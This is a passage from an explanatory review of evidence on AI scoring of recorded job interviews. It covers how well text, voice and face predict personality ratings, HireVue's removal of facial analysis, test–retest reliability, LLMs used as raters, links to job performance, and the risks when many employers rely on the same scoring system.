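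*E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose evidence a recruiter can check. The system first lists observations, each marked with its time in the recording and whether it came from the words, voice or picture. It then scores each quality, giving more weight to the observations that seem relevant. Two people checked 870 observations against the recordings and found that 81% had full support and 7% had no support. Among observations from the picture, 10% had no support.

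E-AVI also uses embeddings of the recording, which nobody can read, so a recruiter who verified every observation on the list would still not know everything that determined the score. When the researchers tested the system on a public set of interview answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ranking. The correlation fell to 0.44 without the observations and to 0.26 without the embeddings.

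### Which channel carries the information

On the AVI-Personality benchmark's test set of 130 people, Zhang and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.123 for the best system that combines channels, 0.125 for the best text model, 0.161 for the best visual model and 0.190 for the best voice model. The first two are effectively tied, since both correspond to a typical error of about 0.35 points on the five-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about which did better. A text model has the best average of all in one passage, but a combined system ranks first in the table and other passages.

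The other gaps are harder to interpret because the figures don't all seem to come from the same test. The figures for Whisper and Emotion2Vec match Li, Luo and colleagues' results on a different group of 64 people. The four squared errors listed for Qwen3-VL match what Zhang, Shan and colleagues reported as absolute errors, which are a different measure.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. The table gives average squared errors across four traits, and lower is better.

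| Study | Label | Words | Voice | Face or video | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Luo and colleagues | Observer ratings | 0.107 | 0.187 | 0.203 | 0.100 |
| Zhang, Shan and colleagues | Observer ratings | 0.157 | not tested | 0.254 | 0.140 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Self-reports | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.263 |

When the software predicts an observer's ratings, most of its accuracy comes from the person's words, and voice and face add a little. This is partly because the questions ask people to describe their own behaviour, and the raters hear the answers.

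When the software predicts self-reports, words no longer have an advantage over voice and video. Voice and video may be relatively more useful for predicting how people see themselves, or no channel may carry much information about self-reports, in which case all of them would have similar errors. Li, Li and colleagues took the first view and chose the best channels for each trait, such as video alone for extraversion and text alone for agreeableness. This lowered the error to 0.252, but they measured it on the same people they had used to choose the channels. On new people, the error was 0.278.

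Text, audio and video contribute more evenly in E-AVI. Its ranking correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.44 without the text, 0.46 without the audio and 0.49 without the video. The human ratings in the dataset cover interview performance as well as personality, and a rater may reasonably count clear delivery as part of a good performance.

### How much of the variation the scores explain

A squared error means little until one knows how much people differ. The natural comparison is the variance, which is the squared error from giving everyone the average rating. The share of variation that a model explains, written R², is then:

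R² = 1 − (squared error ÷ variance)

Zhang and colleagues don't report the variance, but for extraversion it may be 0.268. Two visual models both have that error on extraversion, and their errors also match on the other three traits, as they would if both models predicted the average for everyone, whatever the video showed. If so, R² for extraversion is 0.59 for the best combined system, 0.44 for the best text model and 0.38 for the best visual model.

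The other papers contradict this inference. Li, Luo and colleagues report the same errors for one of the two models but an extraversion error of 0.229 for the other, so the identical rows are probably a copying mistake. The best visual model's result also appears in *EMMR*, where its extraversion scores correlate with the ratings at only 0.05, which means they explain less than 1% of the variation, not 38%.

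Zhang, Shan and colleagues' results allow a sounder estimate, because they include both errors and correlations for the same 130 people. Their combined system had a squared error of 0.138 on extraversion and a correlation of 0.726. With that correlation, at least 1 − 0.726² = 47% of the variance must remain as error. The variance can therefore be at most 0.138 ÷ 0.473 = 0.292, which gives these upper limits for R²:

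| Input | Squared error | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| Words and face | 0.138 | 0.53 |
| Words alone | 0.161 | 0.45 |
| Face alone | 0.321 | −0.10 |

A negative value means that the face-only scores were less accurate than giving everyone the average score. A simpler model that used the action units directly was also less accurate than the average, with an error of 0.299, although its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.22. The face may therefore contain a little information about extraversion, but not nearly enough to score anyone on it.

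The gain from adding the face to the words depends on the number of video frames used and the trait being scored. With three frames around each moment instead of seven, the combined system's error on extraversion rose to 0.164, slightly higher than with words alone. For agreeableness, adding the face made the scores less accurate even with seven frames.

### Why Hirevue stopped analysing faces

HireVue's assessments once used algorithms to link applicants' facial expressions to traits and qualities, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, reports that the company claimed its AI tools could measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

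EPIC took those claims to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, about a year before the company announced the change. It argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and accused the company of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition.

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. SHRM dates the change to March 2020. The company said that language processing had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". The announcement covered only new assessments, so it does not establish how long older ones continued to analyse faces.

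EPIC described the decision as a response to pressure and noted that the company had acknowledged the public outcry. The two explanations could both be true, since a company has little reason to keep a feature that adds little accuracy and attracts a complaint to a regulator. The company's evidence came from its own research, but it is consistent with later academic results, in which facial data adds little once a model has the candidate's words.

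The company published an outside audit of one of its assessments on the same day, and the headline of Kahn (2021), *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, mentions both. But HireVue said it had made the change independently of the audit, which concerned fairness and bias in an assessment for early-career candidates.

Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that Hirevue had stopped analysing applicants' faces but was still using their intonation and behaviour. Hirevue now says that its interview scores come only from the transcript, so it has apparently stopped using the voice too.

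## Do the scores measure personality?

Hickman and colleagues tested whether personality scores from interviews agree with other measures of the same trait, differ from one trait to another, and remain stable when a person records a second interview. They also checked whether their models still worked when people answered different questions.

### Thirty models from three groups of interviews

The researchers collected mock interviews from 1,073 people in three groups:

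- 324 online workers spoke for about three minutes, either on a personal topic or about their dream job and a setback.
- 432 students described themselves, a time they showed leadership and a time they worked well in a team.
- 317 students answered five questions, each aimed at one of the Big Five traits. The conscientiousness question, for example, asked how they kept a long project on schedule.

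A further 99 students recorded the same interview twice, typically about 11 days apart.

For each of the three groups, the researchers built two models for each of the five traits, one to match observer ratings and one to match self-reports, for a total of 30 models. Each model started from hundreds of measurements of a person's words, voice and face. To limit chance matches in such small groups, they used an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weight on every measurement and can set the least useful weights to zero.

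They tested each model with a procedure called nested cross-validation:

1. Split the group into ten equal parts and set one part aside.
2. Choose how severely to shrink the weights, using only the other nine parts.
3. Train the model on those nine parts.
4. Score the people in the part set aside, and correlate their scores with their labels.
5. Repeat until every part has served as the test, then average the ten correlations.

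The people in the test set don't influence the model or its settings, so the result is a fair estimate of how well the model would do with new people from the same group.

### Agreement with observers and with self-reports

On average, the scores correlated with observer ratings at 0.41 and with self-reports at 0.10. The table gives the results for each trait. For the columns on new questions, the researchers applied each model to the two groups that had answered different questions. The last column gives the correlation between the same interviewee's scores in two interviews, for models trained on observer ratings.

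| Trait | Observer ratings, same questions | Observer ratings, new questions | Self-reports, same questions | Self-reports, new questions | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
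| Openness | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Hickman and colleagues wanted their models to match the raters' average at least as well as one human rater would. Their benchmark was the reliability of a single rater's score, which averaged 0.46 across traits among the online workers. The extraversion models clearly exceeded it, and the conscientiousness models came close.

This benchmark favors the software, because an average of several raters is easier to predict than one rater's score. A stricter standard is how well a single rater should correlate with the average of k other raters, which is r / √(r + (1 − r)/k), where r is a single rater's reliability. For the online workers, with three raters, this gives 0.62 for extraversion and 0.68 for conscientiousness. The model reached 0.65 for extraversion but only 0.41 for conscientiousness, so by this standard it could replace a human rater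 of extraversion but not of conscientiousness.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues reported that their automated scores explained 32% of the variation in observer ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness. Squaring the correlations that Hickman and colleagues found for these traits gives a similar average, about 30%. For self-reports, Koutsoumpis and colleagues' scores explained 12% of the variation, compared with about 1% in the earlier study. All eight of their questions targeted these two traits, which may have helped.

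The software was best at predicting ratings of interview performance, where it explained 44% of the variation. It was worse at predicting ratings of the two traits that the questions targeted.

### Five traits or one impression

If the five scores all rise and fall together, they give a recruiter little more information than one score would. Hickman and colleagues compared each score's correlation with the observer rating of its own trait to its correlations with the ratings of the other four. For models trained on observer ratings, these correlations averaged about 0.40 and 0.20, so the scores distinguished between traits, though not sharply. For models trained on self-reports, the two averages differed by only 0.04.

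Human interviewers can do worse than the software. In an earlier study that Hickman and colleagues used for comparison, interviewers' personality ratings had a gap of 0.12, which was smaller than the software's gap in every group.

The averages hide a serious problem with openness. When the researchers applied the models built on the five trait questions to the other group of students, the openness score correlated at 0.30 with observed openness but at 0.46 with observed extraversion. This happened in four of the six tests on new groups, although in one of those the difference was tiny. Part of the cause is that the raters also tended to see extraverted people as open, so an employer who buys both scores may be getting two measures of extraversion.

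Surprisingly, the models trained on the group with trait-specific questions were the worst at separating traits. On new groups, their scores for different traits correlated slightly more with one another than with the ratings they were supposed to match. That group's raters had also agreed with one another least, and good questions evidently cannot make up for unreliable ratings.

### The same person twice

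Across the five traits, test–retest reliability averaged 0.50 for models trained on observer ratings and 0.46 for those trained on self-reports. Personality questionnaires are more reliable even over much longer periods, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years in research that Hickman and colleagues cite. Interviews scored by people had lower reliability, at 0.26 to 0.35, but those interviews were a year apart.

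A reliability of 0.50 is low for deciding who gets rejected. Suppose an employer invites the top tenth of candidates to the next round. If scores follow a bell curve, only about a third of the people invited would score in the top tenth again in a second recorded interview.

Some of the change comes from the candidates, who may tell a different story the second time, and some comes from how the software measures words. In an earlier version of the study, the models counted only broad categories of words, and those trained on observer ratings had an average reliability of 0.58. The models in the final version also counted individual words and two-word phrases, which vary more from one answer to the next.

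A score can be stable without measuring the intended trait. The models trained on self-reported emotional stability had a test–retest reliability of 0.76, the highest for any trait, but when the questions changed, their scores correlated with self-reports at only 0.10, so they hardly measured how emotionally stable people considered themselves to be.

Hickman and colleagues also ran a harder test, scoring each person's first interview with a model from one group and the second interview with a model from another group. If both models measure the same trait, the two scores should agree. For models trained on observer ratings, the correlations were 0.66 for extraversion, 0.53 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for openness, 0.19 for agreeableness and 0.05 for emotional stability, so emotional stability scores from two vendors could be almost unrelated.

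Koutsoumpis and colleagues repeated their interview after seven months and described the scores as "somewhat stable" but less reliable than personnel selection requires.

### New questions, grades and real applicants

Some vendors train a model on one set of interview questions and then let each employer write its own. Hickman and colleagues found that new questions lowered the average correlation with observer ratings only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37, and one conscientiousness model improved from 0.41 to 0.52. They concluded that using new questions may be justifiable. In their earlier work, however, models trained on Twitter posts had failed to transfer to interviews.

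Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that observers in all three groups may have shared the same stereotypes and habits of interpretation. This could explain the good transfer, because a model that learned those habits from one set of interviews would also match the ratings of another set, whether or not the habits were accurate.

School and college grades offer a check on the scores that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the video. Psychologists expect conscientious students to get better grades, and in both student groups the observers' conscientiousness ratings correlated with college grades, at 0.15 and 0.19. The software's scores had no statistically significant correlation with college grades for any trait, and the 20 correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. Its scores correlated better with high-school grades, at 0.09 to 0.21 for conscientiousness and 0.12 to 0.22 for extraversion.

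The software's conscientiousness scores also correlated with results on the ACT, an American college-entrance test, at 0.09 to 0.22. The observers' ratings did too, at 0.17 and 0.23, but self-reported conscientiousness did not correlate significantly with the test. Observers may have mistaken signs of academic ability for conscientiousness, and the models may have learned to do the same. Long words were among the cues that raised the conscientiousness score in all three groups.

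Hickman and colleagues read the academic results more favourably. In one group, the scores explained 6% to 7% of the variation in maths test results beyond what self-reports and observer ratings explained. This shows that the scores contain useful information, but it may not be about personality, because it was missing from both the self-reports and the observer ratings.

All of these people were volunteers in mock interviews. Stevenor and colleagues applied models trained on low-stakes interviews to 107 real job applicants. The models' scores agreed more closely with the interviewers' ratings than with descriptions from the applicants themselves or their referees. Neither the models nor any of these three sources distinguished well between traits. A follow-up on job performance included only 25 people.

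Scores for every trait except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke, even though the models used embeddings that represent what people mean. An applicant who explains in 40 well-chosen words how she keeps a project on time may score lower on conscientiousness than someone who rambles for two minutes.

### Language models as raters

*Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated, on 685 mock applications for a management traineeship, without training them on human ratings. The researchers gave each model the transcript of eight answers and told it which trait each question targeted. They prompted it to act as a personality psychologist and score extraversion and conscientiousness from 1 to 5.

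Scoring with GPT-4 was attractive because it cost less. The human ratings for the project took 31 people more than 1,400 hours and cost over €10,000, while scoring with GPT-4 took less than four hours and €50.

The table compares the two models with a smaller one that the researchers trained on the human ratings. The upper rows show the share of variation explained. The lower rows show correlations between two scorings of the same transcript, and between scores from two interviews with the same 145 people, 7 to 24 months apart.

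| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed extraversion | 40% | 53% | 36% |
| Observed conscientiousness | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| Self-reported extraversion | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Self-reported conscientiousness | none | none | 3% |
| Same transcript twice: extraversion | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Same transcript twice: conscientiousness | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Second interview: extraversion | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
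| Second interview: conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

GPT-4 did impressively well on extraversion, beating a model trained on ratings from these same raters. Its result for conscientiousness depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt didn't mention which trait each question targeted, GPT-4's ratings explained essentially none of the variation in observed conscientiousness. They explained 40% when the prompt named the narrower quality each question targeted, such as organisation or diligence, and the researchers averaged the ratings of those qualities. A slightly different prompt could therefore give an employer a much better or much worse test.

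Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript can get two different scores. Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues cite 0.80 as the recommended reliability for selection, but GPT-4's conscientiousness scores reached only 0.61 across repeated scorings of the same transcripts. Averaging repeated scores easily reduces this inconsistency. If two scorings correlate at r, the average of three has a reliability of 3r / (1 + 2r), which would raise 0.61 to 0.82. But averaging would not remove the differences between one interview and the next.

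Professional recruiters had rated each person on four competencies, such as persuasiveness, and on overall suitability. Both GPT models' predictions had an R² below zero for all five ratings, so predicting the average rating for everyone would have been more accurate.

The GPT models gave high scores to a great many people, which alone can make R² negative, but they were also poor at identifying the best candidates. In simulations of hiring fewer than ten people, the models chose less than 10% of the people the recruiters chose. The overlap passed 50% only when the employer wanted more than 200 of the 685 candidates, and choosing that many at random would give an overlap of about 30%.

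Even so, GPT-4's overall interview scores were highly stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two interviews. The same people tended to score highly both times, but they were mostly not the people the recruiters rated highest. The recruiters' ratings were an imperfect standard, since their averages had a reliability of only 0.56. But in the same project, Koutsoumpis and colleagues trained models on the ratings and explained 44% of the variation in interview performance, so the ratings were somewhat predictable.

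### Lower error is not the same as validity

Newer systems address some of these weaknesses. PersonalityLLM (2026), a language model further trained on rated interviews, first places a person within a range for a trait and then gives an exact score. *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved prediction by 16.6% on one benchmark and 37.9% on another. These percentages show that the scores moved closer to the human ratings, but not whether they better distinguish one candidate or one trait from another.

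Shan and colleagues' own system tackles the problem of new questions. It scores interviews from one study with the help of human ratings from another:

1. A language model rewrites the rated interviews to fit the new set of questions.
2. For each new candidate, the software finds the 50 rated people whose behaviour was most similar, and picks five of them with very different personality ratings.
3. Three language models read these five examples and their ratings, then score the new candidate.
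4. The software averages the three scores.

The researchers tested this in both directions between two collections of interviews. AVI-6, from the 2025 competition, has ratings for four traits, and OPVA has ratings for extraversion and conscientiousness. The average squared error was 44% lower on AVI-6 and 17% lower on OPVA than with the same three models without examples.

Without the rewriting step, the error on OPVA was 0.42, twice as high as with no examples. Giving a language model human ratings from one interview can therefore make it less accurate on another if the questions differ.

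Shan and colleagues report errors, but not correlations with the human ratings or the share of variation explained (R²). The missing figures can be estimated for OPVA because the collection appears to come from the same project as the GPT study. It covers the same two traits and has almost the same number of people (677 compared with 685). In the GPT study, the observers' ratings had standard deviations of 0.83 for extraversion and 0.42 for conscientiousness, or variances of 0.69 and 0.18. The R² values in the table are rough estimates calculated from the reported errors and these variances.

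| System | Extraversion: error | Extraversion: estimated R² | Conscientiousness: error | Conscientiousness: estimated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.224 | 0.67 | 0.279 | −0.58 |
| Three smaller models, no examples | 0.222 | 0.68 | 0.176 | 0.00 |
| Three smaller models, five rated examples | 0.173 | 0.75 | 0.158 | 0.11 |

The best system explains about three-quarters of the variation in observed extraversion and about a tenth of the variation in observed conscientiousness. Its error is still slightly lower for conscientiousness, mainly because the observers gave most people similar ratings on that trait. A buyer who looked only at the error would wrongly conclude that the system measured conscientiousness better.

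GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, assesses extraversion well, but its conscientiousness scores are less accurate than giving everyone the average. GPT-4 had the same imbalance. GPT-5's ranking of candidates could still be useful, but the errors alone don't show whether it is.

The three smaller models agreed with one another fairly well, with pairwise correlations of 0.53 to 0.74 on AVI-6 and 0.75 to 0.80 on OPVA. But models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes, which weakens this agreement as evidence that the scores measure personality. No one in Shan and colleagues' study recorded a second interview, so the results don't show whether a candidate would get the same score again.

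### The evidence for each trait

**Extraversion** has by far the best support. Software agrees with observers about as well as another observer would, and still does when the questions change. The cues also make sense, since people in all three of Hickman and colleagues' groups scored higher if they said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied their smiles more. Talking a lot is part of being extraverted, so a score that rises with word count is less of a problem here than for other traits.

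**Conscientiousness** comes second, but the results vary widely. Hickman and colleagues' models agreed moderately with observers and were fairly stable across interviews. Language models explained between none and 40% of the variation, depending on the prompt. Apart from long words, the cues that appeared in all three groups were saying more and using fewer words such as "yes" and "OK". These cues could just as easily indicate comfort with giving formal answers.

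Vocabulary accounted for more than 80% of the weight in the models that scored **agreeableness** and **openness**. Phrases containing "help" raised the agreeableness score, and "love" raised both scores. These words are plausible signs of the traits, but the scores agreed only modestly with observers' ratings, and the openness scores often tracked extraversion instead.

**Emotional stability** has the weakest support. Scores agreed poorly with observers' ratings and changed greatly from one interview to the next, and models from different groups did not agree with each other. Observers also had trouble judging this trait.

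Shan and colleagues studied honesty-humility, which Hickman and colleagues did not, and cut the squared error from 0.44 to 0.20 by adding rated examples. Judging how well the scores separate people who seem honest from those who don't would also require knowing how widely the ratings varied.

The scores agreed only weakly with self-reports for nearly every trait and method. The best result came from GPT-4 when it rated the narrower qualities separately. Those ratings explained 35% of the variation in self-reported extraversion and 14% in self-reported conscientiousness. Because the researchers tried three prompts on the same people, the best prompt may do somewhat worse on new candidates.

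## Do the scores predict job performance?

An employer may not care whether a score measures conscientiousness, as long as people who score highly are good at the job. Showing that they are requires separate evidence from showing that the score measures conscientiousness.

### How well personality predicts performance

Established personality tests predict job performance only modestly. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined earlier reviews of hiring methods and concluded that they are useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The table gives estimates from a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The correlation between scores and job performance should exceed the figure in the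 last column in about nine out of ten settings.

| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Low-end correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness, asked about behaviour at work | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness, asked about behaviour in general | 0.21 | 0.02 |
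| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Openness | 0.06 | −0.03 |

A well-known 1998 review put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews, 0.54 for work samples and 0.31 for conscientiousness. Much of the difference from more recent estimates comes from a statistical correction. If an employer hires only high scorers, a study of those hired covers a narrow range of scores. This weakens the correlation, so reviewers adjust it upwards. Reviewers had worked out the adjustment from studies of job applicants, then applied it to studies of existing employees, where the range is usually much less narrow. About 80% of the studies were of existing employees.

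In response, Oh, Le and Roth argued that a narrow range of test scores can matter in studies of existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only when the employer hired the top tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test under study. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

The methods at the top of the table have people do or describe parts of a job, while those at the bottom measure general qualities. In a published commentary, *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, Hough and Oswald note that this ranking contradicts the accepted view from 1998. The ranking is unfavorable to personality scores, which look weaker still when combined with other methods. When Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining six methods, including structured interviews and integrity tests, conscientiousness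 got a weight of −0.04, so it added almost nothing.

Automated scores could exceed these figures, because observers' ratings can predict performance better than self-ratings, and software may pick up something useful other than the trait, such as skill with words. But a vendor who claims that a personality score has a correlation with performance well above 0.2 is claiming to beat the usual personality tests, and should be able to show how.

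### The HireVue study of five groups of workers

The best evidence that automated interview scores predict performance is *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Joshua Liff and four co-authors. Four of the five worked for HireVue, which sells the assessments. The authors knew of no earlier research comparing such scores with outcomes that matter to employers.

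The researchers trained the software on real applicants' answers. Thirty paid raters scored the answers on 15 competencies, with at least two raters per answer, using scales that described weak, middling and strong behaviour. The models learned to predict the average rating from the transcript alone, and their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average.

The scores were also fairly stable. People who applied again, to the same employer or another, did so about six weeks later on average, and the correlation between their two scores for a competency averaged 0.72. Hickman and colleagues found a lower correlation of 0.50 for personality scores, although their students repeated the interview sooner.

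The software was less good at telling competencies apart. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, so candidates who scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. The software's communication scores correlated more strongly with its scores for other competencies than with human ratings of communication.

To test whether the scores predicted performance, Liff and colleagues compared people's average scores with results at work in five American samples.

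| Job | Competencies scored | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results and initiative | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 |
| Sporting-goods retailer, call centre | Adaptability, communication, composure, dependability, service orientation | Supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
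| Insurance customer service, call centre | Communication, composure, dependability, problem solving, team orientation | Customer satisfaction surveys | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance, large manufacturer | Safety and compliance | Supervisor's rating | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure, problem solving | Supervisor's rating | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation, weighted by the number of people, was 0.24. With 1,124 people in total, the margin of error runs from about 0.18 to 0.29, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also encouraging that the correlations are so similar across very different measures of performance, two of which don't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

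The software's scores correlate with performance somewhat less than human-scored structured interviews do. The fair comparison is with the interviews' correlation before any statistical correction, which is 0.32. If performance measures have a reliability of 0.60, the value that Sackett and colleagues used, dividing by √0.60 raises the correlations to 0.31 for the software and 0.41 for the interviews. This adjustment is rough, since sales revenue and a supervisor's rating are unlikely to be equally reliable.

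HireVue's marketing had promised more. Even the lowest correlation that Leutner and colleagues claimed in 2021 was slightly above the later study's average.

Four of the five samples were call-centre workers, whose job is largely to explain things clearly. A transcript-based score might predict performance less well for warehouse staff or accountants. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance, so readers can't rule out that other customers' data gave weaker results. Nobody rated the same interviews by hand, so the study can't show whether human raters would have predicted performance better.

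The study also isn't evidence for personality scores, because competencies depend on knowledge and skill as well as personality. The raters judged competencies from how candidates said they had handled or would handle a work situation. On the adaptability scale, for example, a top answer describes someone who quickly adjusts their behaviour to a difficult change and inspires others to accept it. An experienced worker could give that answer because she has learned how to manage change, whatever her personality.

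Liff and colleagues consider one competency, dependability, conceptually similar to the trait of conscientiousness, but another, problem solving, distinct from personality. They averaged the competency scores before comparing them with performance, so the correlation for a group scored on both doesn't show how much dependability contributed. The maintenance workers' score for safety and compliance is perhaps the closest to a test of conscientiousness, and it had the lowest correlation with performance of the five.

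### What a correlation is worth to an employer

Suppose that Maya and the other 799 applicants all complete the interview, and the employer takes the 160 with the highest scores, or the top 20%. If scores follow a bell curve, these people average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean score. Their expected advantage in performance is that figure multiplied by the correlation:

gain = 1.40 × 0.24 = 0.34 standard deviations

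Now take a personality score that correlates at 0.4 with a trait, when the trait correlates at 0.2 with performance. If nothing else links the score to performance, the two correlations multiply:

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so gain = 1.40 × 0.08 = 0.11 standard deviations

If the employer chose 160 people at random, about 80 would be better workers than the average applicant. Choosing by the competency score would raise that number to about 102, and choosing by the personality score would raise it to about 87.

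These calculations assume that performance rises steadily with the score, that everyone who gets an offer accepts it, and that the correlation among applicants is the same as in the research. A more selective employer would gain more, so hiring only the top 40 would raise the gains to about 0.50 and 0.17.

The weakest assumption is that nothing links the personality score to performance except the trait itself. Hickman and colleagues' conscientiousness scores also correlated with college-entrance test results, so such a score might predict performance through academic ability. It would then predict performance better than the estimate of 0.11, but the employer would be selecting for something other than conscientiousness.

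The calculation also doesn't count people who drop out when they see the interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested this with 3,296 people who applied for technology jobs in the United States. Of those asked only to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, and of those invited to a recorded one, 40% completed it. Telling applicants that AI would score the recording made little further difference.

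If only 320 of the 800 applicants finish, the employer must hire half of them to fill 160 places. The gain from the competency score then falls from 0.34 to 0.19, even if those who drop out are no better than those who stay. In the experiment, strong candidates dropped out too. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest when there was no interview, while 44% completed a recorded interview.

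### Personality scores lack a comparable test

The main studies of automated personality scores used mock interviews, so there was no later job performance to predict. Stevenor and colleagues followed up real applicants, but only 25 of them. In a group that small, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 1,200 hires for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, and about 130 for a correlation of 0.24. A vendor with large customers could run such a study.

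Avery and colleagues provide useful evidence from outside the industry, though again about competencies. They had a commercial tool and four professional recruiters score the same 1,019 interviews, then looked up the candidates on LinkedIn a year later. The tool appears to be HireVue's, since it scores the same competencies with the same type of language model, and Avery and colleagues thank Liff for feedback.

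About 44% of the candidates the researchers found had a new job or role. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI scores explained 2.0% of the variation in this outcome and the recruiters' scores 0.6%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08. Neither predicted much, and the difference between them was only marginally significant when the researchers put both scores in the same model.

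The software's advantage may be partly due to scoring the answers more independently. The recruiters' scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, while the software's correlated at 0.49 to 0.56. The recruiters' later scores added almost nothing to the prediction, which suggests that the recruiters made up their minds early.

However, getting a job doesn't show that someone will do it well. People who interview well tend to get both high scores and job offers. If other employers used the same tool, high scores could also have helped candidates get the jobs that the scores appeared to predict.

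### When software asks the questions and people decide

The largest experiment on AI interviews, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested a different use of the technology. The researchers worked with a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

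The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed every applicant's interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants interviewed by a person and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI, an increase of 12%. With AI interviews, the share of applicants who started work was 18% higher, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. Most of that 17% reflects the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

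This is strong evidence that an AI can conduct a routine interview at least as well as a recruiter. Its interviews covered more topics on average, and the researchers think that consistent questions drew out more useful information. But the AI didn't score anyone on personality or anything else, so the experiment isn't evidence for automated scoring. If anything, recruiters relied less on the interview and more on the language test when the AI had conducted the interview.

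The comparison also changed the recruiters' role. They scored human-led interviews only if they had conducted them, but they took no part in the AI-led interviews they scored. They gave higher interview scores to the candidates the AI interviewed, mostly by rating more of them medium rather than low, and their absence from those interviews could explain some of the difference.

After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. He cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

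### When many employers use the same scorer

If a recruiter misjudges Maya, she misses out on one job, but if software misjudges her, she could also miss out on jobs at other employers that use it. Researchers call this dependence on a single system algorithmic monoculture.

The retest figure from Liff and colleagues gives an idea of how consistently a person might score across employers, because their sample included people who had applied to different organisations. Suppose candidates each apply to ten employers, and each employer takes the top 20% of a similar group of applicants. If all ten use a scorer whose results correlate at 0.72 from one interview to the next, about 51% of candidates will be rejected by all ten.

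If the employers use ten different scorers, the results will still agree to some extent. In Hickman and colleagues' study, personality scores from models built on different groups correlated at about 0.35 on average. At that level, about 30% of candidates would fail all ten, compared with 11% if the scores were unrelated.

A retest correlation of 0.72 means that about 72% of the variation in scores is stable. A correlation of 0.24 between scores and measured performance means that they share only about 6% of their variation, or 10% after the rough correction for unreliable measures. Repeated rejection is not an error if the candidate would do the job badly, but most of the stable variation in scores, which carries over from one employer to the next, has no demonstrated connection with how well she would work.

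HireVue lets employers choose different competencies and set different thresholds, which can reduce the problem. The benefit is limited because the competency scores correlate with one another at 0.58, so a candidate who scores low on composure will often score low on teamwork too.

No one knows how often this happens to real applicants. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the interview platform from Avery and colleagues' experiment, but not every customer of such a platform uses its automated scoring. Measuring the harm would require following the same people through applications to many employers, which neither Liff and colleagues nor Avery and colleagues did.

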